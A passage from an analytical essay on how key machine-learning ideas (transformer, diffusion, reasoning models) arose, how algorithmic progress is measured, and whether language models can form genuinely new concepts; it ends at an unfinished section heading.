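Many of the transformer's parts came from existing work. Vaswani and colleagues took the encoder and decoder from earlier translation systems, put a residual connection around each block, and used known methods for normalisation, regularisation and optimisation. Dot-product attention also existed already, except for the division by √*d*. Gundersen (2025), in *A History of Large Language Models*, points out that the paper's title implies its authors did not invent attention. Vaswani and colleagues added multi-head attention, the division by √*d* and, most importantly, the decision to build the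 whole model from attention. That decision goes beyond strict recombination, because Bahdanau and colleagues had designed attention to assist a recurrent network, and the transformer used it to replace one.

#### How the team arrived at it

A footnote to the paper lists each person's contributions. Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models. Noam Shazeer proposed scaled dot-product attention, multi-head attention and the method for representing position. Niki Parmar tried "countless model variants".

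Uszkoreit had been thinking about self-attention since about 2014. After the 2016 paper, his co-authors moved on to using the method in Google's products, and he had to find new collaborators to develop it further. Even his father, a well-known computational linguist, was sceptical. The early transformer was about as good as the best alternatives to LSTMs but no better than LSTMs themselves. Then Shazeer overheard the team talking in a corridor, joined, and rewrote the model in his own way, which improved it greatly. The team spent the following weeks on trial and error, adding and removing parts to see which ones mattered. Llion Jones recalled at an NVIDIA event that they expected removing parts to hurt the model and were surprised when it improved.

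The participants remember the beginnings differently. Uszkoreit describes pursuing a definite idea for years. According to VentureBeat, Jones, who joined later, told a conference that "we didn't actually have a good idea" and that they instead had time and no pressure from management. Both could be right about their own part. The footnote supports Uszkoreit's account of the basic idea, but that idea alone only matched existing methods.

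#### How far they designed it for the hardware

The transformer's inventors say hardware played a large part in its invention. Uszkoreit told the investment firm a16z that two years before the paper, his group had seen LSTM-based translation systems scale badly even on the newest GPUs. Recurrent networks such as LSTMs have to finish one word before starting the next, which leaves most of a GPU idle. In August 2017, Uszkoreit called the transformer "a much better fit for modern machine learning hardware".

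Shazeer explained the problem more fully in an interview for The Batch's *AI Transformed*. On modern chips, arithmetic takes much less time than moving data. When an LSTM multiplies one word's numbers by a table of weights, the chip spends 99% of its time fetching the weights from memory. Processing the whole sequence at once lets the chip use each fetched weight in far more calculations. For example, multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables takes a billion multiplications but moves only a few million numbers. Shazeer later remarked that the algorithms seemed to be following the hardware.

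The √*d* is the clearest trace of this in the design. An older form of attention compared queries and keys with a small neural network, and it worked better than the plain dot product when keys were long. Vaswani and colleagues chose the dot product anyway, because it could use highly optimised code for matrix multiplication, and divided its scores by √*d* to fix the problem with long keys. They suspected that the scores grew so large that softmax's gradients became too small for the model to learn well. If the numbers in queries and keys are random with a variance of 1, the dot product has a variance of *d*, the key length, so with keys of length 64 a typical score is around 8. Dividing by √*d* brings it back to about 1.

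The hardware ruled out recurrence, but people still had to choose between convolution and attention. Other teams had noticed the same bottleneck and built two translation systems, ByteNet and ConvS2S, from convolutions, which also process all positions at once. In those systems, the number of steps needed to connect two words grows with the distance between them. In the transformer it stays constant, and "Attention Is All You Need" gives this as a separate reason for using self-attention.

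The transformer scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German translation test, more than two points above the best earlier result, with much less computation. No other group seems to have published a translation system built purely on self-attention at the time, so of the six ideas, the transformer comes closest to having been developed by only one group. However, Schmidhuber had described a network in 1992 that he and two colleagues showed in 2021 to be mathematically equivalent to a simplified transformer.

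The paper's three reviewers ranged from lukewarm to very enthusiastic, and a crowd stayed at its conference poster until security closed the session. OpenAI and Google both built language models on the transformer in 2018. By March 2023 the paper had more than 60,000 citations, according to USC Viterbi's *USC Alumni Paved Path for ChatGPT* (2023), and a year later it had more than 100,000.

### Diffusion models

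A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. For training, a program takes a real image and mixes in random noise:

noisy image = √*a* × image + √(1 − *a*) × noise

With *a* = 0.64, the mixture is 0.8 parts image to 0.6 parts noise. As *a* falls towards 0, the image disappears. The network is given the mixture and the value of *a*, and learns to predict the noise. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and, at each of many steps, removes a little of the noise it predicts.

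Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced diffusion models in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015). They wanted a model flexible enough for complicated data but simple enough to train and sample from. They drew on physics research into how a system moves from one state to another through many small steps. Breaking the path from image to noise into small steps makes each step easy to reverse. Statistics supplied other tools, including score matching, a way to fit a model without calculating its overall scaling constant, which is often difficult.

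Early diffusion models did not yet produce impressive images, and most of the field was working on generative adversarial networks, which train one network to fool another. In 2019 Yang Song and Stefano Ermon developed a closely related method based on score matching. They trained a network to estimate how to change a noisy image to make it more probable, which is nearly the same as predicting the noise. Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel connected the two methods in 2020. They simplified the training objective to predicting the noise and produced images close in quality to those from the best adversarial networks. By 2022 diffusion was the standard method for generating images from text.

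Sohl-Dickstein's idea took about five years to catch on. He got a workable method from physics early on, but researchers needed a better network and a simpler objective to show how good it was.

### Reasoning models

A language model that answers immediately does only a fixed amount of computation before its first word. If it writes out intermediate steps, it can do more computation and refer back to earlier results. In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that a few worked examples in the prompt were enough to make a model write out such steps. With this technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, Google's largest model solved 57% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 18% without it.

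Maxwell Nye and colleagues had already trained models in 2021 to write out their intermediate steps on a "scratchpad". Large models wrote fluently but failed at problems with several steps, and both groups wanted to fix this.

The next step was to train models to reason well instead of just asking them to. OpenAI released the first widely used model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely, but gave few details. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a full training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

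Its first version, R1-Zero, learned from rewards alone. The model wrote a batch of answers to each problem, and a program checked each final answer, or ran the code if the problem called for code. DeepSeek then compared each answer's reward with the average for its batch:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answers get an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. Nobody showed the model how to reason, but during training its score on a hard American school mathematics contest rose from about 16% to 71%.

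R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 on thousands of readable examples before starting reinforcement learning. It then had the model generate many answers, kept the good ones, trained on about 800,000 samples and ran a second round of reinforcement learning, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes.

Learning from trial and reward was an old idea, and Williams, who co-wrote the backpropagation paper, had published a basic algorithm of this kind in 1992. The new finding was that checking final answers was enough to teach a large model long chains of reasoning. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published a similar method in the same month as DeepSeek. But both companies knew that o1 existed, so at most they rediscovered how to do something they knew was possible. Researchers recognized the importance of the idea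 within months of o1's release, and less than three years after chain-of-thought prompting was introduced.

### The six cases side by side

| Case | Parts that existed | What was new | What prompted it | Who else reached it | Time to recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Chain rule; layered networks | Efficient backward pass; proof that inner layers learn useful features | Rounding errors; later, the need to train inner layers | Linnainmaa, Werbos, Parker, LeCun | 16 years |
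| Convolutional networks on GPUs | Convolution, backpropagation, GPUs, large image sets | Mainly the combination and its scale | Cheap chips and the ImageNet contest | Cireşan's team, a year earlier | 1 year on GPUs; 23 for the trained network |
| Residual connections | Additive memory in LSTMs | A plain, ungated addition around layers | Deeper networks trained worse | Highway networks, months earlier | Months; 18 years from the LSTM |
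| Transformer | Attention, encoder and decoder, residual connections | A whole model built on attention; multiple heads | Slow recurrent networks; distant words | No close match; rivals used convolutions | About a year; 3 from attention |
| Diffusion models | Statistical physics, score matching | Generation by learning to reverse gradual noising | The search for flexible models that are easy to sample | Song and Ermon, by a related route | 5 years |
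| Reasoning models | Language models, scratchpads, reinforcement learning | Long reasoning learned from checks on final answers | Failures on problems with several steps | DeepSeek and Moonshot, after seeing o1 | Months; under 3 years from chain of thought |

In several cases the decisive step was to remove or simplify part of an existing method. ResNet has no gates, the transformer has no recurrence, and R1-Zero had no human examples of reasoning. Ho and his colleagues simplified the training objective for diffusion models. Recombining published components alone would miss these steps, because the components were published with assumptions about what else they needed to work.

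Five of the six became important between 2012 and 2024: convolutional networks on GPUs (AlexNet) in 2012, residual connections in 2015, the transformer in 2017, diffusion in 2020 and reasoning models in 2024. That is roughly one every two or three years. The count is a judgement, and some readers would drop AlexNet because it added so little that was new, or add batch normalisation or scaling laws. But it gives some idea of how rare such ideas are in a field that publishes many thousands of papers a year.

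Because of these delays, some people argue that an idea as important as the transformer may already have been published in a paper with few citations, and that a moderately capable research agent could find it by searching the literature and running experiments. Backpropagation and diffusion fit this argument fairly well. Convolutional networks fit it less well, because an agent that picked them out in 1995 would have lacked the chips and data to show what they could do. It would also have had to distinguish them from the neglected ideas that were not worth pursuing.

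### Multiple discovery

The sociologist Robert Merton made the classic study of ideas that several people reach independently. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he called these cases "multiples" and said that the history of science contained thousands of them. Two earlier sociologists, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, had listed about 150 in 1922. The usual explanation, which Merton noted had itself been rediscovered repeatedly, was that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem.

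Merton went further in a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. He proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", even "singletons", which only one person made. In his view, someone else would have made the same discovery if that person had not published. One of his better arguments, set out by the historian John Hedley Brooke, is that scientists hurry to publish and fight over priority because they expect to be beaten. Wallace, for example, would have published if Darwin had not.

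The weakness is that a singleton can no longer count as evidence against the theory. *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026) reports critics' complaint that talk of multiples doesn't explain singletons or much of what creativity involves. Merton was careful about the word "inevitable". He observed that we usually know who succeeded but not how many others tried and failed. So nobody can say how many researchers a problem needs before a solution becomes likely. If funders reduce the number of researchers working on a problem to avoid duplicated work, they may get no discovery.

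Duplication also helps an idea get noticed. Merton pointed out that a discovery can be published and then lost until somebody makes it again. This happened to backpropagation more than once. In Merton's view, the later discoverers of a lost idea are still needed, because without them the field would not have it.

Merton used multiples to settle an old dispute over whether great advances depend on exceptional individuals or would have happened without them. He thought that a genius's discoveries would have come anyway, but from a considerable number of lesser scientists, each finding a part. People still credit advances in deep learning to exceptional individuals. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, for example, introduced Shazeer as "the single person most responsible for the current AI revolution". According to the footnote in the transformer paper, however, the idea came from one person, several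 of its crucial parts from another, and the evidence that it worked from a team, which fits Merton's view better.

Repeated discovery of the same idea by different people is some evidence, though not proof, that ingenuity hardly matters. The available tools and problems may have more or less contained the idea, so that any competent search of them would have found it. In 2017, parallel chips, the slowness of recurrent networks and the 2016 papers on self-attention together narrowed the options a good deal, and it is hard to believe that the field would have gone another decade without something like the transformer.

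But independent discovery shows only that a particular person was dispensable, not that people in general were. Linnainmaa, Werbos and Rumelhart had different problems and different teachers, but they all had mathematical training and human judgement about what was worth trying. If any one of them had been missing, another person would have made the discovery. The record contains no case in which all the people were missing, so it isn't evidence of what would have happened without them. A large number of research agents might play the same part as Merton's array of lesser scientists, but he was describing people, and he admitted that he didn't know how many it would take.

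### The bias in choosing successes

All six ideas are here because they worked, which distorts the picture in several ways.

Tracing successful methods back to their forerunners makes progress look more inevitable than it was. Any successful method has forerunners in the literature, but failed methods probably do too, and hardly anyone looks for them. In 2017, for example, Hinton and colleagues published work on capsule networks, which group units to keep track of an object's position and orientation. These networks had respectable forerunners, a famous advocate and plenty of attention, but they never displaced convolutional networks. The availability of earlier ideas is therefore a poor predictor of a method's success.

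This selection also makes human inventors look better than they are. Jones recalls that just before the transformer, researchers were making many small changes to recurrent networks, most of which became irrelevant almost immediately. A fair estimate of how good people are at finding breakthroughs would have to include that work and the ideas people failed to have. Jones thinks the field may now be repeating the mistake by making small changes to the transformer. By his account in VentureBeat, anyone doing standard AI research should assume that three or four other groups are doing nearly the same thing. That makes it more likely that several groups will find the same idea independently, but mostly on problems everybody already knows about.

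The recognition times are biased too, because an idea that nobody takes up has no recognition time. The same table compiled in 1980 would have left out backpropagation, and one compiled in early 2019 would probably have left out diffusion. The average delay for good ideas is therefore longer than the table shows, by an unknown amount.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" to describe how an idea can succeed or fail because of how well it suits the chips and software of its day. Shazeer told The Batch that he wasted much of his first few years in deep learning on methods that could never have worked because they used the hardware inefficiently. Some of those methods might work better on other machines.

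A better sample would be chosen without regard to later success, for example by drawing papers at random from a 2014 conference. People who don't know the later history would write down what each paper added and what it relied on before anyone looked up what became of it. Most of the papers would be failures, and the sample would show how often the features that seem telling in the six successes also appear in the failures.

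## Whether progress needs new concepts at all

Premise 1 would be false if machine learning could keep advancing just by running known methods on more computers, or by making many small improvements to those methods. Both have contributed a great deal. The dispute is over how long they could keep contributing without new concepts, and how much their success depended on a few earlier ones.

### The bitter lesson

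The best-known essay on the power of computation is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin.

In Sutton's examples, researchers build what they know about a subject into a program, which improves at once but later stops improving. Meanwhile computing gets cheaper, and a simpler program that relies on search or learning overtakes it. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 used massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton thinks researchers keep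 making this mistake because computing power changes little during a typical project, so human knowledge looks like the only way to improve.

The essay challenges Premise 1 less than it first appears to. Sutton argues against building expertise about chess or speech into systems, not against new concepts in general. Somebody had to invent search and learning methods, and he grants that modern vision networks still use convolution. But his examples do show that a general method can keep improving for decades as computers get faster.

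Small improvements also add up. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a 2013 study in which Katja Grace compared the gains from better algorithms and better hardware in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem. The gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware, and they mostly came in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve. Grace warned that her figures were probably optimistic, partly because people notice the problems where progress is fast.

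AI is unusually well suited to this kind of progress. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that developers can optimise a system directly for the metrics they judge it by, whereas practical and ethical constraints prevent medical researchers, for example, from doing the same. Performance can therefore rise for years while theory lags behind.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

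Researchers compare better methods with bigger computers by measuring both in terms of computation. Suppose an old method needs 100 units of computation to reach a certain loss and a new method needs 25. Switching to the new method has the same effect as quadrupling the computation used with the old one, so it counts as a fourfold gain. If the developer also uses ten times as much computation, the "effective compute" rises 40-fold.

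The gain from a new method may depend on scale. Suppose that reaching a lower loss takes 10,000 units of compute with the old method and 625 with the new one. The gain is then 16-fold, up from 4-fold at the higher loss. Measured algorithmic progress has quadrupled because the developer used more compute, without anyone having a new idea.

Most estimates treat algorithmic progress as a residual, meaning whatever improvement the growth in computation doesn't explain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation of this form:

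loss = *A* / (*N* × *e*^(*pt*))^*α* + *B* / (*D* × *e*^(*qt*))^*β*

*N* and *D* are again the number of parameters and the amount of training text, and *t* is the number of years since a reference date. *p* and *q* are the rates at which methods get better at using parameters and text, respectively. A year of progress therefore has the same effect as enlarging the model and its training text by fixed percentages.

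Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval about 5 to 14 months). Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, this is a 22,000-fold gain. Physical computing budgets grew about a million-fold over the same period. The researchers credited scale with 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance and algorithms with the rest. They estimated that the transformer gave a 7.2-fold gain (interval 3.3 to 45.7), or about a fifth of all algorithmic progress when counted in doublings.

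Those figures are good evidence against Premise 1, since they attribute most of the progress to scale and most of the rest to improvements other than the transformer. But the equation assumes smooth progress, so it cannot show whether progress came in jumps. It also assumes that loss falls with scale at the same rate for transformers as for older networks. The 22,000-fold gain is an extrapolation, and no model in the data showed it. Ho and colleagues warned that some methods may help only at large scale, which would make the extrapolation misleading.

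### One large change or many small ones

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training models themselves. They compared LSTMs, transformers resembling the 2017 original, and transformers with later refinements, all with under 30 million parameters. In each case, the loss above an estimated floor of 1.9 fell as a power of the computation *C*:

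- LSTM: *C*^−0.067
- 2017-style transformer: *C*^−0.089
- Modern transformer: *C*^−0.093

Switching from LSTMs to transformers made the curve much steeper, while later refinements hardly changed its slope. These exponents imply that a 2017-style transformer's advantage over an LSTM slightly more than doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to a training budget of about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, roughly the long-run trend level for notable models in 2023. They estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. Because gains multiply, the shares below are fractions of the total number of doublings.

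| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Kaplan's division of the budget to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

At the scale of their experiments, all the changes they tested produced a combined gain of only 7.9 times. The finding that a few large changes dominate therefore applies to large budgets.

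The result conflicts with Hestness and colleagues' finding that better architectures lower the curve without making it steeper, but they compared LSTMs with another recurrent network, not with transformers. Later evidence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite one study of acoustic models that found a steeper slope for transformers and one study of translation that found little difference between architectures.

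The extrapolation is also fragile. Changing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% either way moves the total from 3,360 to between 485 and 35,860, even if the curves still match the experiments at 10¹⁶ operations. Anson Ho, who co-wrote the 2024 study, complains in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the method involves "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude. Few people have tried to scale LSTMs, so finding better settings for them might also narrow the gap. Still, the two largest changes accounted for most of the gain in all of Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity tests.

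If these estimates are roughly right, much of what looked like continual invention was one idea, the transformer, becoming more useful as compute budgets grew. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers appears to gain 63% in efficiency a year when measured against LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers is a constant factor of two. A rising curve of algorithmic progress therefore doesn't show that researchers are still having important ideas.

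This supports both sides, because the field improved for years without replacing the transformer, but those improvements depended heavily on its invention. Gundlach and colleagues infer that future progress may also require fundamentally new architectures. A single transition is weak evidence for that, and the next largest gain, Chinchilla's correction of a scaling exponent, was close to tuning.

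### Later estimates and the role of data

Later estimates of algorithmic progress in language models range from a 3-fold to a 20-fold gain in efficiency per year. Ho's guess is about 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He finds this rate hard to explain by new algorithms alone. At 10-fold a year, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, should differ in efficiency by a factor of about a million, yet their designs are broadly similar. He suspects that much of the difference comes from better training data and methods that help more at larger scale.

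Ho also takes seriously the researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism that the 2024 study assumed every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. Correcting this could cut the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth. Even when estimates agree, the agreement can be accidental. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three that imply a halving time of six to eight months, and points out that two concern the cost of training a model and the third the cost of running it.

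In a September 2026 experiment for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and a colleague measured the effects of data and model design separately. They paired model designs with public text collections from 2019 to 2025, trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a 12-fold gain, and better model designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. The designs ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, so the experiment covers six years of progress within the transformer era.

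Much of the gain from data came from gathering more of the web and filtering it better, for example by training a classifier to predict which text will improve a model. This is strong evidence that progress can continue for years without a change of architecture. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted that automated researchers could probably find many such improvements by trial and error.

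But filtering works on a limited supply of text, and most of the collections came from the same crawl of the web. Large models may also benefit less from careful filtering because they can learn more from mediocre text. The 3.7 times figure probably understates the value of the work on models, much of which made larger training runs possible instead of making small ones more efficient. None of these estimates fully captures improvements made after the initial training, such as teaching models to reason.

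### What ablation misses

Researchers often estimate a component's value by ablation, which means removing it, or restoring an older version, and measuring how much worse the model gets. These estimates are misleading when one idea depends on another.

Suppose idea A doubles a model's efficiency. A later idea, B, triples the efficiency of models that already have A but does nothing without it. Together they give a sixfold gain. Removing B cuts the gain from sixfold to twofold, so B seems to contribute a factor of three. Removing A also disables B, so A seems to contribute a factor of six. Multiplying these factors gives 18, three times the true gain. Testing A when it was new would have shown only a factor of two.

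Gundlach and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested four refinements of the transformer. Undoing them one at a time suggested a combined gain of 3.55 times, but undoing all four at once showed a gain of only 1.33 times. When they included the switch from LSTMs to transformers, the separate tests suggested a gain of 21.7 times, but the measured total was 7.9 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the original.

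Ablation can also undervalue an early idea that later ones build on. Rotary encoding, a newer way to mark word order by rotating the queries and keys in a transformer's attention layers, improved training efficiency by 44% in Gundlach and colleagues' tests. An ablation attributes that gain to rotary encoding, even though the method depends on attention. Ablations in small models can also undervalue components that mainly keep very large training runs stable.

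A fairer method is to average an idea's contribution over every order in which the ideas could arrive. In the example, A's gain is then about 3.5 times and B's about 1.7, which multiply to the correct total of six. Ho and colleagues used this kind of averaging to divide credit between scale and algorithms. It solves the double counting but cannot show what people would have invented without a given idea. Without the transformer, for example, researchers might have spent those years improving convolutional translation systems.

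### Research around one architecture

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that ideas can win because they suit the available hardware. If so, the transformer's dominance doesn't prove that it is better than the alternatives. Hooker also warned that increasingly specialised chips make it more expensive to "stray off of the beaten path".

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies her warning to transformers. If companies optimise chips for transformers, researchers may neglect methods that work badly on those chips but could prove better in the long run, such as diffusion models for text. Researchers will then keep making small improvements to the transformer, partly because their chips favour it, and those improvements may never lead to a better architecture.

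This only partly supports Premise 1. Text diffusion already exists as an idea, so it may lack only hardware and investment. A field can be stuck on one architecture without needing new concepts, if a good alternative has already appeared in a neglected paper.

Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and now works at the AI company SSI, also thinks concepts are scarce. He told Patel in November 2025 that scaling had crowded out other approaches and left the field with more companies than ideas. In his view, 2012 to 2020 was an age of research, 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling, and the field is now returning to research with much bigger computers. He argued that training text is finite and that another hundredfold increase in scale would help but not transform everything. He also thinks models generalise far worse than people, which suggests to him that a basic principle of learning is missing.

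Sutskever added that testing a new idea doesn't take the largest computers. AlexNet needed two GPUs, and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer became standard only after it had succeeded at larger and larger scales, so a small company might not recognise the next one. Gundlach and colleagues' figures support Patel. The transformer's advantage was fairly small in small models, so it may take large experiments to recognise a good idea, even if it doesn't take them to think of one.

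SSI had raised $3 billion to pursue its own research, so Sutskever has an interest in the claim. Transformer's 2026 article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon. It also described well-funded attempts to find something else. In one, David Silver, formerly of DeepMind, had raised over $1 billion for a company to build systems that learn from experience rather than from human data. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, put the chance at about 50% that "one or two big ideas" are still missing.

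The age of scaling also involved new ideas. Sutskever acknowledged that companies had moved from scaling the initial training to scaling reinforcement learning. That move depended on the finding behind reasoning models, so in this case a new concept gave the field something else to scale.

### How much of the premise survives

Machine learning can progress without new concepts. Better data, larger compute budgets and modest refinements improved transformers for years. It is much harder to defend the claim that such progress can continue without limit, because under a power law each further improvement takes much more computation. With the modern transformer's exponent of −0.093, halving the loss above the floor takes about 1,700 times as much computation. If compute budgets double every six months, as they did for much of the deep learning era, that increase takes more than five years, and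 the next halving requires another 1,700-fold increase.

A small fall in loss can bring valuable new abilities, so this calculation cannot show when progress would stop mattering. But budgets cannot grow exponentially forever, and better algorithms may not make up for slower growth. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise a system's abilities only if there is enough training compute to exploit them. Researchers could then keep finding improvements that have no effect until more compute is available.

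A new concept can relieve these limits by making the curve steeper, as the transformer seems to have done, or by giving researchers something else to scale. The defensible version of Premise 1 is therefore that known methods can sustain progress for some years while computation and data grow, but probably not indefinitely. Nobody knows how many years, but Clark's forecast that AI systems will be able to build their own successors by the end of 2028 requires only a few.

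## Whether machines can form new concepts

If known methods cannot sustain progress indefinitely, the field will at some point need a new concept, and Premise 2 is that AI systems cannot supply it. Three theoretical arguments for this premise are that language models only interpolate between things people have written, that training discourages them from disagreeing with accepted knowledge, and that they can't pick the few good ideas out of the many bad ones. All three concern today's models and the agents built on them, not machines in general. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known critics of language models, has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, including science.

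### The interpolation argument

*Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026), published by Machine Learning Street Talk, an interview programme about AI, gives the fullest version of this argument. A model that minimised its training loss completely would memorise its training text. Real models have too few parameters for that, so they compress the text, and as a side effect they give some probability to sentences nobody has written. Budd and Scarfe therefore see a model's novelty as an accident of failed copying, like the mistakes someone would make writing out *The Lord of the Rings* from memory.

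Budd and Scarfe cite a study by Timothy Nguyen of DeepMind, who compared language models with simple rules that predict the next word from the few words before it. On simple stories, a small model's prediction matched that of at least one of his roughly 400 rules 78% of the time. For a larger model on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%. Budd and Scarfe admit that this doesn't explain how a model chooses among the rules, and that a person under the same restriction could still write an original story.

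Critics mainly complain that models don't understand the ideas they use. Someone who knows how an idea developed can extend it to a case with nothing similar to copy. On puzzles with simple abstract rules, reasoning models scored up to 77.7%, against 73% for people, but more of the models' correct answers than people's relied on the wrong rule.

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun also says that a pure language model produces one word after another and never searches for an answer that meets a goal. He adds that it predicts words, whereas scientists look for a representation that leaves out whatever they cannot predict. Some planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky, which was hard to explain until astronomers described the Earth as another planet circling the Sun. It then became obvious that a planet appears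 to go backwards when the Earth overtakes it.

### What "interpolate" means

Budd and Scarfe don't define interpolation formally, and a lot depends on the definition. In mathematics, interpolating means estimating a value between known ones. If you know the temperature at noon and at two o'clock, estimating it for one o'clock is interpolation and estimating it for five o'clock is extrapolation. When each example consists of many numbers, the usual definition counts a new example as interpolation if it is a weighted average of known examples, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

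Every number in such an average must lie between the smallest and largest known values for that position. This becomes unlikely as the examples get longer. Suppose there are *n* known examples, each made of *d* independent random numbers. The chance that a new example stays within the known range at every position is

((*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1))^*d*

If the numbers that describe each example were independent, a new example from the same source would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of falling within the range of 1,000 known examples on all 5,000 numbers. The numbers in real images and texts depend heavily on one another, which raises the chance. Even so, under the strict geometric definition, a model that copes with new inputs probably extrapolates much of the time, so the claim that models only interpolate is hard to defend.

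Whether the transformer would count as interpolation depends on what we measure. Suppose we score each system from 0 to 1 on its use of recurrence and on its use of attention. Sutskever's 2014 translation system gets (1, 0) and Bahdanau's perhaps (1, 0.5). Any average of the two has a recurrence score of 1, so the transformer, at (0, 1), is well outside their range. But Uszkoreit's 2016 model, which used attention without recurrence for a different task, is also at (0, 1). If we include it, the transformer doesn't look new, because neither score measures what it took to make the approach work for translation. Scoring recurrence also seems obvious only because somebody has since thought of removing it.

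People who say that models interpolate usually mean, more loosely, that models combine what is already in their training data. By that standard most of the transformer was interpolation too, since nearly all of its parts had appeared in print. If the transformer counts as interpolation, a machine that only interpolates might produce a similar breakthrough. If it doesn't, defenders of Premise 2 have to show that models cannot take that kind of step, and Nguyen's word-prediction results don't show this.

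Budd and Scarfe could reply that the process matters more than the product. A monkey that typed *Hamlet* by chance could not do it again, whereas a system that understands its subject should succeed repeatedly. This standard is reasonable and testable. Budd and Scarfe also concede that AlphaGo's Move 37 was an authentic creative discovery, although they note that researchers later trained opponents that beat a still stronger Go program 97% of the time by exploiting its blind spots. They credit AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose programs and an automatic test selects the best, with finding a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the record that had stood since 1969. They attribute such successes partly to the constraints that engineers built into the system, and say they are not claiming that AI can never be creative.

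LeCun's point about search is also somewhat weaker now. He accepts that some systems generate and rate many candidates, though he calls this a very primitive kind of search. Research agents go further by running experiments and using the results to decide what to try next.

### The training-incentive argument

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, blames the way developers train and test models. In a 2025 essay, *The Einstein AI model*, he describes himself as a straight-A student who became a mediocre researcher. He could predict what an examiner would ask but found it hard to question what he had learned. He thinks developers are now producing similar "very obedient students", because they test models on hard questions with known answers and design them to be compliant assistants. He contrasts this with Copernicus, who contradicted nearly everything he had learned.

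According to Fortune (2025), Wolf also said that great discoveries and works of art are seldom the most likely output, which is what a language model learns to produce. A measure called the Creativity Index, which Budd and Scarfe describe, provides some evidence for this. It scores a text by how easily someone could rebuild it from snippets of other texts. Professional writers and historical figures did better than language models, and training on human feedback made the models' scores worse. But the index measures originality of wording, and a new idea can be stated in ordinary words.

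A language model's most likely output depends on its input, which is the best reply to the objection that predicting text confines it to orthodox ideas. After a page of orthodox textbook, the likely continuation is more orthodoxy. After a request for the strongest case that the textbook is wrong, the likely continuation is an unorthodox argument, and the training data contains plenty of those, including Copernicus's. Developers now also reward models for things other than predicting text. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct final answers, however it reached them. Similarly, a system rewarded for lowering a network's loss earns that reward whether or not the field would approve of its method.

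This reply works only where somebody has already posed a question and provided a way to check the answer, and Wolf cares most about asking new questions. He anticipated the obvious counterexamples, calling Move 37 a straight-A answer to a question posed by the rules of Go and saying that a real Einstein equivalent would have invented the game. He also expected AI models to produce at least one proof more elegant than the best mathematicians' but did not think it would count. In mathematics, he would want a system to connect unrelated fields and open a new area of research.

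Wolf's standard is higher than Premise 2 requires. The transformer's inventors, like their rivals, were working on a known question, how to avoid slow recurrent networks. By Wolf's standard, the transformer might therefore be only a very good answer to an existing question. If so, machines could produce equally important breakthroughs without meeting his standard.

### The selection argument

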